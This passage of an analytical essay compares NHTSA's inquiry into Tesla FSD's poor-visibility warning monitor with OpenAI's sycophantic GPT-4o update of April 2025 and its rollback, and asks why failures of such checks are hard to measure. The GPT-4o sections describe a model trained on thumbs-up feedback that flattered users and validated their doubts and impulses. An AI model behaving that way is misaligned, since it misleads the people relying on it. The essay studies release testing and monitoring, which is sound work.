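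The investigation at first covered FSD's whole response to poor visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a letter sent that November, described the alleged defect as a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately" to such conditions. The agency asked how many visibility alerts each car had produced on the drive that ended in a crash, and how long before the crash the last one came.

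By March 2026 the alleged defect had narrowed to the monitor's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. On 18 March NHTSA closed the evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, a more detailed investigation, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The new total includes model years 2025 and 2026, so the increase doesn't mean the problem had spread.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the evaluation, reports that the number of crashes under review had risen to nine, while the number of deaths remained at one. Seven of the crashes were identified through reports under the standing order or from the media, and two through the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no complaints from vehicle owners.

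NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings where the warning was missing or late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

An alert can come too late to help. The stopping-distance formula from the stop-sign experiment gives about 85 metres for a car travelling at 100 km/h, assuming a one-second reaction time and a friction coefficient of 0.7. At that speed, the car covers 85 metres in about three seconds. If the alert comes less than three seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle, even an attentive driver can't avoid a collision by braking alone. NHTSA has not published the intervals for the nine crashes.

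### Tesla's update and the three crashes it might have affected

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its report on 27 June 2024, seven months later, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The dates suggest a connection but don't prove one, and Tesla may have examined the crash before it filed the report. NHTSA says in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, that Tesla submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes.

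Tesla estimated that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. This is weaker than saying it would have prevented them, since an earlier warning helps only if the driver has time to respond and does so. With only nine crashes, the estimate is also imprecise. If they were a random sample of all such crashes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share affected would be about 7 to 70 per cent. Because the estimate comes only from crashes, it doesn't measure how many false alarms the update causes on ordinary drives.

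In March 2026 NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, but it raised concerns about the system both as first deployed and as later updated. Tesla had told investors in April 2025 that direct photon counting eliminated the loss of camera performance in glare. If that is right, the technique might help with low sun but not necessarily with fog or dust, which block or scatter light before it reaches the camera.

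Nobody knows how many similar crashes there have been. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. The same limitations would make it hard to build a validation slice for fog or dust.

The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents, which it describes only as potentially related. According to Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), it asked Tesla for data on 22 reported incidents in December 2025, but the public letter doesn't indicate how many involved poor visibility.

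### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, contains 24 groups of questions. Several request the data needed to evaluate a monitor. The requests concern two versions of the monitoring software, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker.

| Information requested | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
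| Number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test sets | Whether Tesla could measure the miss rate in each condition |
| Correct alarms, false alarms and misses, with the alarm threshold and any changes to it | Which errors Tesla accepted in exchange for fewer of the other kind |
| Time from the first sign of poor visibility to its recognition, and from there to the alert | Whether a driver has time to act |
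| Changes since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility | Whether fewer false alarms led to more misses |
| Reasons for changing the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removing its chime | Whether Tesla tested how drivers respond to the quieter alert |

The last two rows concern the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Drivers may start to ignore an alert that sounds too often, as the engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* did, but they may also overlook a quieter one. Tesla may have had good evidence for its changes, and NHTSA's request for it doesn't imply that the changes were wrong.

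The agency also wants everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public. In another question, the agency lists public statements, including Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they match what the system can do. Tesla states on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. A driver who believes the broader claim may rely on the warning more than a driver who has read the website.

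### Tesla's position and the state of the inquiry

Tesla's detailed answer to the allegation isn't public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argues that releasing its responses would help competitors and allow others to damage its brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (August 2025) confirms that a later response has no public version either.

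In April 2026 a federal judge ruled on a request by *The Washington Post* for Tesla safety records. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the judge found that crash narratives and software versions qualify as confidential. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat Tesla's analysis of the nine crashes or check which software each car was running.

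An engineering analysis is required before a recall (FOX 13 Seattle, *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, 2026, citing Reuters), but it doesn't have to lead to one. The July letter still refers to an "alleged defect". Tesla had until 12 August to answer most of the questions. On 6 August NHTSA (2026) gave it until 23 September to answer the one about reducing false detections and false braking. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the inquiry as examining whether the system recognises poor visibility.

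### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released its update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, each with its own weight.

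The feedback signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial individually, but believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can cause trouble together. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point lower than a frank one, and user feedback scores it 1.5 points higher. If user feedback has weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the flattering answer's advantage is

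$$-(1-w) + 1.5w = 2.5w - 1.$$

This is negative as long as $w$ is below 0.4. Suppose $w$ starts at 0.25 and two different changes each add 0.1. With either change alone, training still favours frank answers. With both, $w$ rises to 0.45 and training favours flattery.

The result resembles overoptimisation, but OpenAI hasn't published the reward scores or human judgements needed to confirm that. The problem didn't require any change in what users wanted, because OpenAI had changed the training signal, which changed the model's answers.

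### Release tests that looked good

Before release, OpenAI tested the combined model offline on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results for the model's behaviour generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

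This A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to training. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the test. A longer test might have helped, because people can enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later. OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

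Some expert testers on staff who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. The measurements had not detected this. The testers didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time. The company had to choose between these subjective impressions and good results from evaluations and users, and it launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

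OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. A small one could have been useful. Evaluators could give the old and new models 200 prompts in which a user describes a bad plan, and count how often each model endorses it. If the rate rose from 10 to 20 per cent, the difference would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the test would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant change. It is harder to decide beforehand that sycophancy is worth measuring and to agree on which answers count. A test of bad plans alone could miss part of the problem, because Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, and OpenAI's description includes validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

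### The rollback and the promised changes

OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback for two days after the release. It says that by Sunday 27 April, the model clearly wasn't behaving as intended. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users had complained widely before the rollback. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of these complaints from the effect of its internal monitoring, so it's unclear whether its monitors would have detected the problem by themselves.

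Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a very large number of people were exposed to the sycophantic version within a few days.

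OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- It would add sycophancy evaluations and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release.
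- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

It also said that it would revise how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

Both of OpenAI's accounts appeared within about a week of the release, so they describe plans and can't show whether the plans worked. Testing that would require running the same sycophancy evaluation on models from before and after the changes, with prompts OpenAI hadn't used in training. It would also help to know how often the new rules have stopped a launch. A low sycophancy score for a later model would be only weak evidence that the new process works, because OpenAI also promised to change its training methods and system prompts.

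### Why one took days and the other took months

Tesla's monitor is designed to detect the right hazard, and the dispute is over whether it does so reliably and early enough. More labelled examples of dust and glare, a lower alarm threshold or another sensor might improve it. OpenAI's tests didn't measure sycophancy, though they may have accurately measured what they were designed to. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, but a test for sycophancy or more attention to the testers' unease could have.

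In both cases the check depended on the same information as the system it was checking. Fog that hides a car from FSD also affects the images the monitor uses, and users' approval influenced both GPT-4o's training and its A/B test. A developer can look for this weakness before release by asking whether a single fault could cause the same error in both the system and its check.

The GPT-4o problem was discovered sooner, mainly because it occurred more often and was easier to see. Many users could recognise flattery in an ordinary conversation and complain about it the same day. A missing visibility warning matters only in certain conditions, and a driver who sees the road well enough may never notice that the warning was absent. NHTSA found the Tesla problem through crashes, which are rare and become known late. Glare, fog and dust already existed when Tesla released the software, so a check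 for changes in the overall mix of driving conditions might have shown nothing unusual.

OpenAI could restore its earlier model from its own servers. A rollback is less useful to Tesla if, as NHTSA suspects, the earlier version of the monitor had the same weakness. A software update also cannot add radar to a car built without it.

### The successes that nobody reports

A single well-documented case can prove that a type of failure is possible. The GPT-4o case shows that an update can pass offline evaluations and an A/B test and still be bad enough for its developer to withdraw it. This conclusion is fairly secure because OpenAI was admitting its own mistake. The Tesla documents show less for now because NHTSA's account is preliminary and Tesla's reply is confidential.

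Cases like these can't show how often a check fails. Suppose cars with FSD engaged enter poor visibility $E$ times, the monitor misses a share $m$ of these events, and a share $c$ of the misses lead to a crash. The expected number of crashes is

$$N = E\,m\,c.$$

If one miss in 1,000 leads to a crash, nine crashes could come from 90,000 events with a monitor that misses 10 per cent of them, or from 9 million events with a monitor that misses 0.1 per cent. The crash reports would look the same in both cases, even though the first monitor's miss rate is 100 times the second's.

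Senators Markey and Blumenthal, critics of Tesla's safety claims, note in a letter that manufacturers don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel, so nobody can calculate crash rates from federal crash reports alone (Senator Markey's office, 2026). NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode as part of this investigation. That would give a crash rate per mile with FSD engaged, but not the rate per mile in fog or glare, which is needed to judge the monitor. The senators also point out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the most serious crashes may be the most likely to be missing from its automatic records.

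Nine crashes are also too few to compare fog with glare or one software version with another. In its earlier inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. That inquiry was broader, so the difference in numbers doesn't mean FSD's visibility problem is rare.

When a check works, the public usually hears nothing. If a driver takes over after a warning, no crash report follows, and if a developer's tests stop a bad update, users never see it. Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, ten of which have a serious flaw, and its tests stop nine of the ten. Another company prepares 100 updates, only one of which is flawed, and its tests stop nothing. The public learns of one failure at each company, so the public record doesn't show how differently their tests performed.

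Many failures also go unreported. A monitor may miss fog on an empty road without consequences, and a model may become slightly more flattering without anyone complaining. So we can't tell from the published cases whether people overestimate or underestimate how well such checks work. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o by May 2025, which is too few to estimate the rate of harmful releases precisely. If the April update was one of the five and the other four did no harm, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.5 to 72 per cent.

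The cause of a known failure can remain uncertain. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and says only that each change may have played a part. Separating the effects of user feedback, memory and fresher data would require training eight models, one for each combination of the three, and measuring sycophancy in each. Each of the other changes OpenAI mentions would double the number of models. In the Tesla case, engineers could replay recordings from before the crashes through different versions of the monitor. This would show when each version would have raised an alert, but not how the driver would have responded.

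Developers can measure how often their checks succeed if they count successes as well as failures. Tesla could take a random sample of drives, including those without an alert or a crash, and have annotators mark when visibility became poor. Test cars with radar or lidar could provide an independent reference. As with the earlier fog slice, extra drives from foggy or dusty places would make the estimate more precise. The monitor's reliability would then be the share of poor-visibility events that produced a timely alert.

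A developer could record every update that its release tests stopped and why, but this record would omit the flawed updates that passed unnoticed. To estimate what share of flawed updates the tests catch, the developer could train some models with known flaws, such as mild sycophancy, and put them through the normal release process without telling the testers which they are. If the process stops 18 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 68 to 99 per cent. The estimate covers only the kinds of flaw that the developer planted.
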